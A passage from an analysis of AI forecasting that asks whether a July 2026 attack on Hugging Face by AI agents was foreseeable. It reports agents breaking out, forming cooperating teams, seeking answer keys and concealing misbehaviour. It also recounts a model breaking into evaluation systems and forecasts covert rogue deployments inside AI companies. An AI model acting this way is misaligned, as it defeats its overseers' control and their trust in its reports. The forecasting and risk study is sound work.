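The AI Digest respondents are the main exception to "almost everyone". They were selected for their interest in AI, and their benchmark forecasts for 2025 were about right. A reader who had relied on their forecasts instead of the average superforecaster's would have been less surprised by 2026, though still surprised by AI revenue.

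Todd's findings most strongly support an earlier date for forecasters who still rely on the pace of progress before 2024. By the end of 2025 he had stopped averaging the two trends, and he says his forecasts became more accurate. A forecaster who has already made the same correction would overshoot by moving the date earlier again.

### Was the Hugging Face attack foreseeable?

The July 2026 attack is the closest thing yet to a test of forecasts about covert action. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI disclosed the attack, argues that people should have expected the models to be capable of it.

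Several tests supported that view. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol consistently took over a realistic simulation of a company's network, a task the institute estimated would take human experts several working days. GPT-5.6 Sol also found previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software when the security company Irregular tested it. AISI had also described a small precedent for the motive. After it accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking task, the model tried to get into the evaluation's own systems and set off a security alert.

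But all these results came from the newest models. Epoch AI's index of hacking ability shows Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol well above the earlier trend. Someone who had read the latest test reports in early July could have known that an attack this difficult was possible, but a forecast extrapolated from older models would have put it later. Epoch AI was also writing after the event, and picking out the evidence that pointed to an attack is easier than publishing a probability beforehand.

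Cotra joined the investigation in August and was surprised by many of its findings. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had assumed either that a few agents had escaped separately or that one had started several helpers. She had not expected agents to form large teams or to sacrifice their own chances of success to help the group. She had also thought they wanted the answer keys, and she had never seen agents try to cover up misbehaviour in such sophisticated ways.

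Epoch AI and Cotra do not really contradict each other. Epoch AI's argument concerns the ability to break into systems, which organisations had tested, and it appeared before METR revealed how many agents had taken part. Cotra was mostly surprised by how the agents organised themselves and by their goals, which tests of single agents would largely have missed. Cotra studies AI risk professionally and had come third among 421 forecasters in the 2025 survey, so it is hard to argue that a better-qualified forecaster would have predicted this behaviour.

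### From benchmarks to covert capability

The 2025 survey supports the earlier warning that skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range questions. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate in forecasting benchmark scores. Epoch AI notes that Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, for example, disagree about timing partly because they disagree about what benchmark scores mean.

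Tetlock's study of experts suggests similar caution, because expertise helped people predict the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to borders. Covert capability combines several subjects, and forecasts have been more accurate in some than in others. Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's hacking ability, both in the 2025 survey and in the trend that Mythos broke, which is a reason to expect the technical skills earlier than older forecasts imply.

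There are few forecasts to grade on concealment or on cooperation between agents. The Hugging Face attack suggests that cooperation can appear suddenly once many capable agents find a way to communicate. The agents' concealment in that attack was poor, but Cotra thinks they could easily have been much stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automated scorer.

The wedding-planning task in Cotra's list is probably the best guide to long operations that involve people. Planning a wedding takes months of dealing with caterers, photographers and guests, and few of the steps have an answer that a computer can check. Cotra expects the poor reliability and judgement of today's agents to cause serious problems in a project like that. A covert operation across many organisations would involve similar work and would also have to stay secret. If AI is ahead of forecasts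 in hacking but still cannot organise a wedding, the date when it can run such an operation will probably depend on when it can manage the work with people. As discussed earlier, this matters less for an operation inside an AI company.

Cotra has also made one of the few direct forecasts of covert capability. In August 2026 she wrote that leading AI agents would likely be able to set up a covert and persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, which means by February 2027. Her forecast has some of the faults that Muehlhauser found in much older ones. "Likely" could mean 60% or 90%, and she does not say how long a deployment must survive to count as persistent. The missing threshold matters because METR had already concluded in the spring that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, though not robust ones.
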